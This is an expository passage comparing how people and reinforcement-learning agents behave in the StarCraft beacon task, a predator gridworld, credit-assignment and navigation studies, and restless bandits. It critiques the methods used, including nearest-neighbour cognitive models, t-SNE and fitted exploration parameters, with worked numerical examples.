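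Euclidean distance could also hide a concept that the layer represents clearly. Suppose one unit switches from 0 to 1 exactly when green blocks orange, while the other 255 vary independently with the positions of the beacons, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Between two random scenes, those 255 units contribute about 127.5 to the squared distance, and the blocking unit contributes at most 1. The nearest vector would then be almost no help in detecting blocking, even though that one unit is enough to identify every blocking scene.

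This weakness comes from nearest-neighbour matching, not from anything specific to human memory. *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, a page in the explainable AI toolkit XAITK, describes the group's method as k-nearest neighbour with extra terms for cognitive effects, and lists "Normal k-Nearest Neighbor limitations".

### Three clusters where the expert has four categories

As a check, Somers and colleagues applied t-SNE to the layer's activity. This technique plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. The plot had three clusters, for green only, orange only and both, and the blocking and non-blocking points overlapped completely. The researchers took this as confirmation that the agent had three categories instead of the expert's four.

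However, t-SNE starts from the same Euclidean distances in the same layer, so it is not an independent check. It can also lose structure that the distances contain. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) gives an example of a dataset that t-SNE draws as a single blob, even though all but one deliberately placed point divide easily into two clusters. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves that for a very large number of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the picture that best meets t-SNE's criterion squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny region, where most lie beside a point that was originally far away. The StarCraft agent's activity may not resemble either example, but overlap in a t-SNE picture is weak evidence that two groups are the same.

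Some overlap between the two groups is also to be expected because the green beacon can lie squarely across the path, just touch it or miss it by any distance. Even a layer that encoded blocking well might therefore show no gap between them. The three clusters correspond exactly to the colours on the screen. Those colours make the inputs differ before any training, so an untrained network might produce the same clusters, but Somers and colleagues do not report testing one.

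### The layer does not choose where to click

Somers and colleagues chose the 256-unit layer because they wanted one that was abstract and "spatially invariant", so that it would respond to the kind of scene regardless of where things were. They note that it selects the type of action and not the location. But the agent has to click in both kinds of scene, so whether it goes around a beacon depends entirely on where it clicks. The part of the network that chooses the location might therefore hold spatial information that the 256-unit layer lacks.

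In the design by Vinyals and colleagues, that part of the network passes the game's image through a 5 × 5 pixel filter and then a 3 × 3 one, and a final step turns the result into a score for every possible click. Each score therefore depends on a patch of only 7 × 7 pixels in the main view and another in the overview map, plus general information such as the player's resources. On a 32 × 32 image, the size Somers and colleagues use as an example, one patch covers about 5% of the area. A patch contains the soldier and both beacons only if they are very close together.

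If Somers and colleagues kept these filter sizes, the network's design largely explains the agent's behaviour. The network can learn to give orange pixels the highest score and green pixels the next highest, so the agent clicks on orange whenever it is present. It has no good way to pick out the piece of empty ground that would take the soldier around the green beacon, because most empty ground looks the same within a 7 × 7 patch. The 256-unit layer receives input from the whole map, but its output does not feed into the choice of location. Even if this layer represented blocking perfectly, the agent would probably still click straight on the orange beacon.

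This supports the explanation that Somers and colleagues rejected, that the agent cannot go around, but doesn't show that the agent has the concept. But the same layer also feeds the critic. Because the agent always heads for orange, it gets the high reward in non-blocking scenes and the low one in blocking scenes. The critic can predict these rewards accurately only if the layer distinguishes the scenes, so training should push the layer towards encoding blocking, even though the agent never learns to avoid the green beacon.

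### A concept with negative salience

In 2019, Somers and colleagues used the beacon game again, with a display for people watching the agent. They reduced the model's memory to 20 examples and again matched them on the network's activity. This time they also blended the stored actions and calculated the cognitive salience of "green", "orange" and "blocking". These labels came from the true state of the game, not from the agent. According to the paper, the model matched examples by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, "just as in" the 2018 study, but the 2018 paper specifies Euclidean distance.

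For one blocking scene, the display correctly predicted that the agent would select orange. The presence of the orange beacon influenced this prediction most, while the green beacon had a small negative salience and "blocking" had a larger negative one. Somers and colleagues argue that these saliences, and the absence of any move around the green beacon, show the user that the agent has not formed the concept.

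But blocking counts against "select-orange" in the model, as one would expect of a player who takes blocking into account. If blocking played no part in the agent's decision, its salience should be about zero, as it was for water in the package loader.

The negative sign may come from the labels in the model's memory. Suppose the memory holds one example of each of the four kinds of scene, all equally likely to be recalled, similarity is the negative squared difference, and MP/τ is 1. The table gives the saliences for "select-orange" in a blocking scene, first with the agent's choices in memory and then with the expert's.

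| Feature | Agent's choices stored | Expert's choices stored |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | +0.375 | +0.25 |
| Green | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Blocking | +0.125 | −0.25 |

When the model stores the agent's choices, "blocking" has a slightly positive salience, because every blocking scene contains an orange beacon and the agent always selects it. The salience becomes negative when the blocking example is labeled with the expert's choice, "select-around". The 2018 model stored the expert's choices, while the 2019 paper describes storing the agent's. If some of the expert's labels remained in the 2019 memory, the negative bar would reflect what the expert would do and would not be evidence about the agent's concepts.

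### How to decide between the two explanations

A simple first test would compare the critic's estimates for pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the green beacon blocks the path. The researcher would keep the soldier and the orange beacon in place and move the green beacon just off the path, at the same distance from the soldier. If the estimate is consistently lower when the green beacon is in the way, the layer distinguishes the scenes. If the estimates are the same, the critic is missing a difference in reward that it was trained to predict, which would support Somers and colleagues.

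To find out whether the agent could use the distinction, the researcher could add a scripted "go around" action, freeze the network up to and including the 256-unit layer, and train only the output that chooses between this action and a direct click. If the agent learns to go around only in blocking scenes, including new arrangements, the layer already held enough information and the agent only lacked a way to act on it. If it fails, but succeeds when the whole network can learn, the layer probably lacked the concept. The researcher would also need to repeat the test with an untrained network, because even random weights may preserve enough of the layout for a new output to learn from.

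Changing the network's activity directly would also help. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such an experiment on an agent that pushes boxes around a grid. When researchers added the network's representation of "never step here" to squares on the shortest route, along with a signal pointing along a longer one, the agent took the longer route. If the beacon agent's critic uses the concept of blocking, adding a representation of blocking to the 256-unit layer should lower the critic's estimate.

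The ACT-R method needs to be tested on an agent that does walk around the green beacon. For that agent, the model should recall "select-around" in nearly every blocking scene and hardly ever in the others. If the model still confused the two kinds of scene, the confusion that Somers and colleagues found in 2018 would not be evidence of a missing concept.

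## Where do a person and an agent differ when both play the same game?

In the beacon study, Somers and colleagues compared an agent with an expert's labels, not with a person's recorded play. The gridworld study by Mitsopoulos and colleagues includes records of both human and agent play, so the two can be compared directly.

### The predator game

The game takes place on a 10 × 10 grid. The player can move in four directions or wait, and has to reach a goal square before a predator catches it. The predator works out the shortest path from the player to the goal and places itself on that path. It chases the player if the player comes within two steps, but goes back to guard the goal if the chase takes it more than three steps away from the goal.

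An expert player baits the predator instead of dodging until it happens to move out of the way. The player stops two steps away and waits for one step, so the predator advances to the adjacent square. The player then steps aside, and the predator moves to the square the player just left. The path to the goal is now open, and the predator stays one step behind unless the player makes a mistake, such as running into a wall.

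The agent was an A2C network that received the grid as a 10 × 10 image. The memory-based models used the eight distances and angles described earlier instead of an image. Mitsopoulos and colleagues collected 500 episodes from the network and 500 from an expert human player. They used 80% of each player's data to set up its model and tested the model's move-by-move predictions on the other 20%. Each model then played 500 episodes by itself.

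| | Person | Human model | Agent | Agent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached the goal | 98% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Correct predictions of the player's next move | – | about 75% | – | about 85% |

### Different moves, one strategy

Most of the mismatches between the models' predictions and the players' moves were probably harmless, because the models won 94% of the time despite them. If every prediction had an independent 85% chance of being right, the agent model would match seven of the agent's moves in a row only about 32% of the time. At 75%, the human model would do so about 13% of the time. Mitsopoulos and colleagues point out that moving left and then down leads to the same square as moving down and then left. From three columns and three rows away, there are 20 equally short routes to the goal, and players who take different ones may be following the same strategy.

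Accuracy also depends on how consistent the player is. Suppose two moves are equally good on 40% of steps, and the player picks between them at random. Even a perfect model of this player would be right only 80% of the time, because it could only guess on those steps. The human model's lower accuracy may therefore mean that the person's play varied more, not that the model fits people less well.

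The lost games are more worrying. The agent never lost, but its model lost about 30 of 500 games. In each of those games, the model made a choice that the agent probably would not have made, so explaining that choice would not explain the agent.

### How to find a divergence

Researchers can compare two players' models at three levels: single predictions, whole paths and the influence of each feature. For single predictions, they give both models the same situations and note where the answers differ. But many of these differences will come from the models' errors. If the person and the agent always made the same move, and their models made independent errors at the rates in the table, exactly one model would be wrong, and the models would therefore disagree, in 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 32.5% of situations.

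One remedy is to have the human model predict the agent's moves and the agent model predict the person's. If each model does much worse on the other player, the two players probably do act differently. Mitsopoulos and colleagues do not report this test. The test should also use situations that both players faced. A memory-based model's recall probabilities always add up to 1, so it makes a prediction even when nothing in its memory resembles the present situation.

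Comparing paths removes many of the harmless differences. Mitsopoulos and colleagues plotted each player's distance from the goal, and when it waited, over the last seven steps of successful episodes. Each cognitive model's curve stayed close to that of the player it modeled. Both players baited the predator, but the person tended to walk straight towards it before waiting, while the network tended to move to a square diagonal to it.

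If the predator counts distance in moves, a player two squares straight ahead and a player one square across and one up are both exactly two steps away. The predator takes the bait in either case, so the players share a strategy but carry it out differently. The choice of position could still affect the length of the route. A player who waits head-on has to step sideways, which brings it no closer to a goal directly behind the predator. If the player waits diagonally and the goal is further along the same diagonal, the predator advances into one of the two squares between them, and the player can step into the other and get closer to the goal. An agent that discounts later rewards would have a reason to learn the shorter route. This could explain the network's habit, but nobody has tested it.

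The recorded paths alone show the difference between head-on and diagonal approaches. The cognitive models mainly add cognitive salience, which shows how much each feature influences a choice. Just before the wait, the angle to the goal had the most influence on the agent model's choice of direction. At the waiting step, the distance to the predator had far more influence on the choice to do nothing. This shift makes sense because the predator attacks only when the player is close enough.

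However, Mitsopoulos and colleagues showed these saliences only for the agent model. They expected the human model's saliences to be similar but did not present them, so they did not compare the person and the agent by salience. If they were right, the distance to the predator would influence both models about equally, and any sign of the head-on or diagonal habit would have to come from another feature, most likely the angle to the predator.

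The human data also came from the researchers themselves. They knew the predator's rules, so their use of the waiting trick does not show that other people would discover it. They call the difference in approach slight but do not say how large it was. The study compared one expert record with one network, so the difference could come from a personal habit or an accident of one training run. Mitsopoulos and colleagues presented the study in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a workshop, and it works better as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about people and agents in general.

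### How people and algorithms learn from a delayed reward

Mitsopoulos and colleagues noticed informally that people seemed to pick up the waiting trick after about one encounter with the predator. Their models could not explain this, because the models imitated players who had already learned the game. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, compared people and algorithms while both were still learning. They studied the credit assignment problem, in which a learner has to work out which moves contributed to a reward that arrives only at the end of a series of moves.

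Players moved through an 11 × 11 grid with obstacles and four targets of different values. They lost 0.01 points for each move and 0.05 for each collision with an obstacle, while the targets were worth between 0 and 1. An episode ended at the first target or after 31 steps, and every player had 40 episodes on the same grid. In simple grids, the best target was one step further from the start than the nearest lesser target. In complex grids, it was four steps further, so the lesser target was more tempting.

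Nguyen and colleagues tested three instance-based models that learn from outcomes, plus Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose a player reaches a target worth 0.8 on its tenth move. The methods give credit as follows:

- The equal-credit model stores 0.8 for all ten moves.
- The exponential model stores 0.8 for the last move and slightly less for each earlier one, down to 0.99⁹ × 0.8 = 0.73 for the first.
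- Q-learning updates each move as it happens, using its estimate for the next square. After the first success, only the tenth move reflects the target's value. The value spreads back to the earlier moves over later episodes.
- The fourth method, IBL-TD, uses the same step-by-step update as Q-learning but stores the results as instances in memory.

The Q-learning program kept a table with a separate estimate for every move on every square. It had no neural network, so it was not a deep RL agent, although many deep RL agents use the same kind of update.

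In the first experiment, 206 people saw the outline of the grid and their own position. In the second, 194 people saw only their current square, its coordinates, the number of steps taken and the result of the last move. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the second display to match the information the models had. The table shows how often each group reached the best target, and how often it did so by a shortest route, averaged over all 40 episodes.

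| | Simple: best target | Simple: shortest route | Complex: best target | Complex: shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, grid visible | 71% | 66% | 48% | 43% |
| People, one square visible | 63% | 55% | 24% | 17% |
| Equal credit | 80% | 14% | 73% | 37% |
| Exponential credit | 79% | 18% | 67% | 42% |
| IBL-TD | 68% | 49% | 62% | 44% |
| Q-learning | 67% | 46% | 61% | 40% |

The equal-credit model found the best target most often but usually took a roundabout route. In simple grids, it used a shortest route in only about 18% of its successes, compared with 93% for people who could see the grid. Under its credit rule, a ten-move route and a twenty-move route to the same target both leave memories worth 0.8, so the rule does little to steer the model toward a shorter route, and the model keeps repeating whatever worked.

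Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equal credit matches human performance best, but this depends on the measure. Equal credit reproduces the shape of people's early learning, when Q-learning and IBL-TD often reach no target. But Q-learning and IBL-TD are closer to people on both measures in the averages for simple grids. No single rule accounts for both how quickly people find the target and how directly they walk to it.

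The differences come from the paths that people and Q-learning took. In the first ten episodes on simple grids, Q-learning made 0.466 repeat visits for every new square it entered, compared with 0.012 for people who saw the grid and 0.119 for people who saw one square at a time. People also began with four moves in a straight line more often, in about 70% of these early episodes compared with 55% for Q-learning. By the last ten episodes, Q-learning had caught up, beginning this way about 95% of the time.

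In the last ten episodes on complex grids, people with the restricted display still went to the nearest lesser target 28.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% for Q-learning. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people settled for a good enough reward, while the algorithm had explored enough early on to find a better one.

Two features of the design complicate these comparisons. First, people had more information than Q-learning even with the restricted display. The instructions told them they were on a grid, so they knew that the square at (3, 4) is next to the one at (3, 5), whereas Q-learning treats the two squares as separate entries in a table. Second, the best target was in a straight line from the start on the simple grids, but the complex grids had an obstacle on the direct path. People's straight-line habit therefore helped them only on the simple grids, so the tempting target may not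 be the only reason they did worse on the complex ones.

Nguyen and colleagues had not fitted the settings of the models in the table to people. When they did fit Q-learning to people with the restricted display on complex grids, it reached the best target 25% of the time, close to the human rate of 24%. But the fitted model moved at random on 31% of steps and had a discount factor of 0.576, which makes a reward ten steps away worth about 0.4% as much as an immediate one. People may be that erratic and short-sighted in this task, or these settings may just be the easiest way to make Q-learning fail as often as people do.

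### Similar routes with less variety

*Navigational Behavior of Humans and Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rigoli, Patil and colleagues, 2021) compared 192 people with 20 deep RL agents as each crossed a 40-by-40-metre virtual field to reach a target without hitting obstacles. People saw the field in first person and steered with a keyboard. The agents received the direction and distance of the target and used 11 simulated rays to detect what lay ahead. They trained for 5 million steps, earning +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision or for running out of time.

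The 108 scenarios combined 18 arrangements of obstacles, two starting points and three target positions. Rigoli and colleagues counted a route as preferred if at least 10% of a group's attempts followed it. People had more than one preferred route in 41.67% of scenarios, and agents did in 27.78%. The two groups had exactly the same preferred route or routes in 73.15% of scenarios.

On average, 98.45% of the agents' mean path lay within the interval that covers the middle 95% of individual human paths. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the interval is wide wherever people spread out. A mean path can also be one that no agent took. If half the agents pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average path goes through it, and may still fall within the human interval.

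The distances between individual paths are more informative. The table gives the average sideways distance between pairs of paths, on the researchers' scale.

| Position of the target | Two people | Two agents | A person and an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side as the start | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Middle | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Opposite side | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

An agent's path was typically at least as close to a person's path as another person's was. The agents therefore behaved much like average people, but without the same variety. Some of this uniformity was to be expected, because all 20 agents had the same network design and the same reward, while the 192 people had different habits and levels of skill.

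In one of the rare scenarios where the agents and people took different paths, only 25.6% of the agents' mean path lay within the human interval. Most agents curved around the obstacles, while nearly all the people went almost straight between them.

Rigoli and colleagues then fitted one steering model to both groups. The model, which Fajen and Warren developed to describe how people walk, has no memory and does not plan. It treats the target as something that pulls on the walker's heading and obstacles as things that push it away. If φ is the heading and ω is the rate of turning, the turning acceleration is

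a = −bω − k(φ − θ_g)(e^(−c₁d_g) + c₂) + Σ_i r(φ − θ_i) · e^(−c₃|φ − θ_i|) · e^(−c₄d_i)

Here θ_g and d_g are the direction and distance of the target, and θ_i and d_i are those of obstacle i. The damping b resists turning, the attraction k pulls the heading towards the target, and the repulsion r pushes it away from obstacles. The push fades when an obstacle is far away or well off to the side. The researchers kept the four constants, c₁ to c₄, at their published values. For each path, they searched for the values of b, k and r that made the simulated path most like the real one.

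Both people and agents had the least damping when the target was in the middle, and both had weaker repulsion when the target was on the opposite side than when it was in the middle. The agents' attraction to the target also changed with its position, but people's did not change significantly. Rigoli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents' behavior was more finely tuned to each type of route. The evidence for this contrast is limited, because people's values varied so widely that a real change could have gone undetected, while the agents' values were so alike that even a small change would have been detectable.

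### Checking a shared strategy inside the network

People and agents may take similar paths without finding their way by similar means. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2025) describes a task designed to give more direct evidence of strategy. Each square of an 8 × 8 grid showed an object, and the layout changed on every trial. Players first learned where the goal and a few landmarks were, then moved by choosing either a direction or a neighbouring object. Both kinds of response led to the same squares, but choosing a direction suggests that the player is thinking about where the goal lies, while choosing an object suggests that the player is thinking about what comes next.

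The study included 401 people over three experiments and 20 deep RL agents. The agents were recurrent networks trained on many different grids, so they could handle a new one without changing their weights. When free to choose, the agents picked a direction on 73.2% of steps, while people did so on 73.8% of steps in open grids and 63.6% in grids with obstacles. Both groups chose objects more often when next to the goal or a landmark. Obstacles, however, slowed the agents overall but had no such general effect on people. When players could use only directions, people lost more efficiency in grids with obstacles than in open ones, while agents lost slightly less.

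To find the two strategies inside the agents, Lan and colleagues identified the ten units in each network whose activity best predicted the output for directions, and the ten that best predicted the output for objects. Disabling either set impaired the agent most when it could use only the corresponding strategy. When the agent could use both, disabling either set made it rely less on the corresponding kind of response. The agents therefore depended on partly separate units for the two strategies. The researchers intervened only in the networks, so the experiment cannot show that people's brains separate the strategies in the same way.

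## Do reward-learning agents explore as people do?

Lan and colleagues' navigation agents could handle a new grid without changing their weights. Researchers have also studied agents of this type, called meta-RL agents, on a much simpler task called a bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees the reward from each choice. A bandit task has no routes to compare, so researchers compare fitted parameters instead.

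In a restless bandit, the payoffs drift. An option that gave low rewards 50 trials ago may now be the best one, but the player can find out only by choosing it over an option that currently gives high rewards. Players therefore have to keep exploring, and a model fitted to their choices can separate their reasons for exploring.

### Keeping track of drifting payoffs

The simplest learner uses the delta rule. After choosing option c and receiving a reward R, it updates the option's value v:

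v_c ← v_c + α(R − v_c)

α is the learning rate. If α is 0.3 and an option valued at 50 gives a reward of 60, its value rises to 53. The other options keep their old values, no matter how long ago the player last tried them.

The Kalman filter, or Bayesian learner, stores an expected payoff μ and an uncertainty σ for each option. It also replaces the fixed learning rate with one that depends on uncertainty:

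κ = σ² / (σ² + σ_o²)

Here σ_o measures how much single payoffs vary around the option's true average, and it equals 4 points in the task below. Suppose option A has an expected payoff of 50 and an uncertainty of 4, and option B has an expected payoff of 48 and an uncertainty of 10. The learning rate is 16/32 = 0.50 for A and 100/116 = 0.86 for B. A payoff of 60 would raise the expected payoff to 55 for A but to 58.3 for B, because the old estimate of B is more uncertain.

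Choosing an option multiplies its variance, σ², by 1 − κ. Between trials, every expected payoff moves slightly towards 50 and every variance grows:

μ ← λμ + (1 − λ) · 50

σ² ← λ²σ² + σ_d²

When λ is 0.9836 and σ_d² is 4, the uncertainty about an option settles at about 3 if the player chooses it on every trial and rises towards 11 if the player never chooses it. The player therefore tried option A within the last few trials and has not chosen option B for about 50 trials.

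### Uncertainty and habit in the same choice rule

The softmax function that gives recall probabilities in the memory-based models can also turn these estimates into choices. It works on a score for each option, which in the fullest version of the rule is

score_i = μ_i + φσ_i + ρH_i

A consistency parameter, β, multiplies the scores, just as 1/τ multiplies the match scores in those models. When β is low, the player often picks a lower-scoring option by chance, which researchers call random exploration. The parameter φ is the number of points the player adds to an option's score for each point of uncertainty. A positive φ means directed exploration, in which the player chooses an option because its value is uncertain, and a negative φ means the player avoids uncertainty.

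The last term is for perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of their reward. H_i is the strength of the habit of choosing option i:

H_i ← H_i + α_h(I_i − H_i)

I_i is 1 if the player chose option i on the last trial and 0 otherwise. If α_h is 1, only the last choice counts. At lower values, older choices matter too, which researchers call higher-order perseveration. ρ sets how many points a full-strength habit is worth.

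The table applies the rule to options A and B with β = 0.2. The bonus is the extra habit score A has from recent choices.

| φ | Perseveration bonus for A | Score of A | Score of B | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 48 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 54 | 58 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 5 | 59 | 58 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 58 | 0.77 |

Suppose the third row describes a real player, but the researcher's model has no perseveration term. A probability of 0.55 requires the scores to be 1 point apart, so (50 + 4φ) − (48 + 10φ) = 1. The researcher would estimate φ at about 0.17, when its true value is 1. For the player in the fourth row, the estimate would be −0.67, so someone who seeks out uncertainty would appear to avoid it. Leaving perseveration out of the model tends to hide exploration because players know most about the option they keep repeating.

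### Agents that learn with fixed weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on a long series of two-armed bandits, each with new payoff probabilities. On every trial, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward as input. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it new bandits. The network still tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one. Since its weights could no longer change, it had to be learning through the activity it carried from one trial to the next.

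Researchers cannot look up such a network's learning rate, but they can estimate it by fitting a model to the network's choices. Behrens and colleagues had earlier found that people learned faster when payoffs were changing quickly than when they were stable. Wang and colleagues' network did the same, with learning rates thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 that the training algorithm used to adjust its weights.

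*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper on the same kind of agent, includes a useful check on this method. The researchers fitted delta-rule models to the network and to a program that used the delta rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.5. The fitted rate rose in volatile periods for the network but not for the program, so the fitting procedure had not created the effect. The models also fit the network better when they allowed for occasional choices unrelated to value, which the researchers took as a sign that the network's own method was not exactly the delta rule.

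The same paper describes an agent that gave up reward to get information. In this five-trial task, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. The agent learned to choose the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. A player who tried the ten ordinary arms one by one until finding the best one would average 11.

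Meta-RL agents can therefore learn to explore for information when their training rewards it. But this agent had learned in training exactly which arm was informative. In a restless bandit, by contrast, any neglected option might have become the best, and a positive φ indicates a general preference for checking such options.

### People and networks on one restless bandit

*Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) compared people and meta-RL agents on a restless bandit with four options and 300 trials. The human data came from 31 men who had taken a placebo in an earlier drug study by Chakroun and colleagues.

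The researchers first tried 24 network designs, which combined two types of recurrent unit, two training algorithms, noise or no noise in the network's internal activity, and three settings for the term that keeps a policy random during training. They judged the designs by cumulative regret, the total points a player loses by not choosing the best option. The design with the lowest regret used LSTM units, which have gates that control what the network remembers. It had internal noise, no added randomness in the policy, and A2C training.

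Thirty networks of this design did about as well as the people. The data were 4.3 times as probable if the two groups had equal average regret as if they did not, which is moderate evidence that they did. But the median person switched options on 31.5% of trials, compared with 14.5% for the median network.

To explain this difference, Tuzsus and colleagues fitted 21 models to every player. Nine used the delta rule and twelve used the Kalman filter. The models in each set combined different terms for perseveration (none, the last choice only, or a longer history) and for directed exploration. Some exploration terms used a rough substitute for uncertainty, such as the number of trials since the player last chose the option. Only the Kalman models could use σ.

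The Kalman filter with a longer choice history fitted both people and networks best. The best model for people also included the φσ term for directed exploration. The best model for the networks left this term out, but the version with it fitted almost as well. The researchers therefore compared the groups using the model with this term, in which a φ of zero means no directed exploration. The table gives the median for each group, with the range across individuals in brackets.

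| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the model predicted correctly | 66.6% (38.5 to 90.4) | 79.3% (67.5 to 89.5) |
| Consistency, β | 0.175 (0.045 to 0.305) | 0.113 (0.070 to 0.191) |
| Perseveration, ρ | 9.66 (−3.97 to 22.6) | 16.6 (6 to 28.4) |
| Habit step size, α_h | 0.568 (0.108 to 0.980) | 0.644 (0.233 to 0.913) |
| Directed exploration, φ | 1.32 (−2.01 to 5.40) | −0.234 (−3.23 to 1.29) |

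Unlike the networks, people showed directed exploration. The evidence for a difference in φ was very strong, with a Bayes factor above 100, so the data were over 100 times more probable if the groups differed than if they did not. The evidence that the networks perseverated more was also strong, with a Bayes factor of 76, but the Bayes factor for α_h was only 2.3. The ranges overlap for every parameter, so some people explored less than some networks.

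Perseveration (ρ) is measured in points, so its effect on choice also depends on β, which determines how much each point matters. Multiplying the two medians suggests that a full-strength habit adds roughly 1.7 to the log-odds of choosing an option for people (0.175 × 9.66) and 1.9 for networks. The networks' habits were much stronger relative to payoffs, but their direct effect on choice was only slightly larger. The groups differed more in their response to uncertainty. An extra 6 points of uncertainty adds about 1.4 to the log-odds for people and subtracts about 0.2 for networks. People probably switched more often mainly because uncertainty drew them to neglected options, rather than because they had weaker habits.

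### How secure is the difference?

Tuzsus and colleagues tested whether the method could recover known parameters by simulating 100 players, fitting the model to them and comparing the estimates with the true values. The correlation between the two was above 0.76 for every parameter except α_h, for which it was 0.49. But the simulated players resembled people, with a mean ρ of 5.84 and a standard deviation of 4.2, so probably at most one of them had a ρ as high as the networks' median of 16.6. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method separates habit from exploration in players with habits as strong as the networks'.

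In both groups, the fitted model also predicted more switching than occurred, so it was missing some tendency to stay with the same option. As the worked example shows, an unmodelled habit lowers the estimate of φ. The networks' φ was negative, with a Bayes factor of about 20 for a value below zero, and Tuzsus and colleagues interpret this as aversion to uncertainty. It could also result from habits that the model didn't capture. The finding that φ is positive in people is more secure, because the same error would have made the estimate too low.

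The restless bandit also makes reward and uncertainty hard to separate. Players choose the options they think are good, so they usually know least about the options they think are poor. One task from psychology avoids this problem by controlling what the player sees first, but the player then makes only one to six free choices per game.

### What happens inside a network when it switches

Tuzsus and colleagues then examined the activity of the networks' hidden units, which carry information from trial to trial. They reduced this activity to three dimensions, which captured 73% of its variation on average. The activity formed a separate cluster for each of the four options. The clusters overlapped when the network's estimate of future reward was low, and most switches between options happened where they overlapped.

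That estimate closely tracked the last reward, with a correlation of 0.97, and the network was more likely to switch when the estimate was lower (−0.80). This resembles win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy in which the player repeats a choice after a high reward and switches after a low one. A player who followed it strictly would switch much more often than the networks did, so the researchers suggest that the networks combined it with strong perseveration. Neither win-stay-lose-shift nor perseveration requires keeping track of which options are uncertain.

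A separate statistical model predicted the network's choice from its hidden activity. It was right on 99.6% of trials when the network repeated its previous choice and 70.2% when it switched, compared with 25% for guessing. Tuzsus and colleagues conclude that switches were not simply random choices. The result does show that the network usually favoured a particular new option before it switched. However, this design adds random noise to the hidden units. Noise that pushed the network towards another option would also appear in the hidden activity, so the statistical model could predict a switch even if no strategy produced it.

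### Larger networks do explore

The networks in the 2024 study had only 48 hidden units. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with six network sizes, from 48 to 576 units, and 30 networks of each size. It tested a theory that perseveration saves effort, because a player with limited resources can simplify decisions by repeating old choices. If so, larger networks should repeat themselves less and explore more.

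| | 48 units | 576 units | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cumulative regret | 1,394 | 1,209 | 1,390 |
| Mean switch rate | 15.0% | 12.9% | 29% |
| Mean β | 0.118 | 0.163 | 0.168 |

As predicted, directed exploration increased with network size. In the 576-unit networks, φ averaged 0.80, reliably above zero. The human mean was 1.48, but the Bayes factor for a difference was 0.97, so it is unclear whether the largest networks explored less than people. The earlier finding that networks lack directed exploration therefore applies to small networks of this design, not to meta-RL agents in general.

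The prediction about perseveration was only partly correct. Larger networks relied less on choices before the most recent one, but ρ stayed much the same. It averaged 15.9 in the largest networks and 10.9 in people, a difference with a Bayes factor of 15. The largest networks also switched less than the smallest, even though they explored more. Flimm and colleagues suggest that the largest networks directed their switches better.

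The φ values may not be directly comparable. The 2024 paper gives σ_d², the growth in variance between trials, as 4, while the 2025 paper gives 2.8 but reuses the earlier fits for people and the 48-unit networks. Unless one of these values is an error, the larger networks' uncertainties were on a smaller scale, which would make their φ about a fifth too high compared with people's.

It is also unclear whether exploring helped people. Those with a higher φ switched more (a correlation of 0.45), and those who switched more had higher regret (0.56). Flimm and colleagues report a U-shaped relationship in which people who explored moderately did best, but their quadratic coefficient is negative, which would make the curve an arch. Perseveration did not correlate reliably with switching in either group.

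People may have explored for reasons the task did not reward. Flimm and colleagues suggest that participants were curious or were looking for a pattern, which real environments usually contain but this one did not. The networks learned only from the rewards in their training, so they had no such habits to bring to the task. They were also trained on bandits whose payoffs drifted faster than those in the test, although the researchers doubt that this fully explains the networks' stronger perseveration.

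### The two-step task

Exploration is about which option to try, whereas psychologists designed the two-step task to study how a player uses the result of a choice. A model-free learner repeats actions that came before a reward. A model-based learner knows where each action usually leads and works out which one is most likely to reach the reward.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* describes a version of the task in which the player chooses action 1 or 2 and then goes to place X or Y. Action 1 leads to X 75% of the time and to Y 25% of the time, and action 2 does the reverse. In each episode, one place gives a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. The better action therefore leads to a reward 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and the other action 30% of the time.

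Suppose the player chooses action 1, arrives at Y by the rare route and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 1. A model-based learner switches to action 2, because it is the usual way to Y. Researchers measure how often a player repeats the first action after each kind of trial:

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, reward | Stays | Stays |
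| Common route, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare route, reward | Stays | Switches |
| Rare route, no reward | Switches | Stays |

People usually show a mixture of model-free and model-based behaviour. Reward makes them more likely to repeat their choice overall, but less so when they reached the reward by the rare route. The meta-RL agent showed what the 2016 paper calls a "perfectly model-based profile". This seemed surprising because A2C, the method used to train the agent, is model-free. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists the emergence of model-based behaviour among the findings that Wang and colleagues' theory explains.

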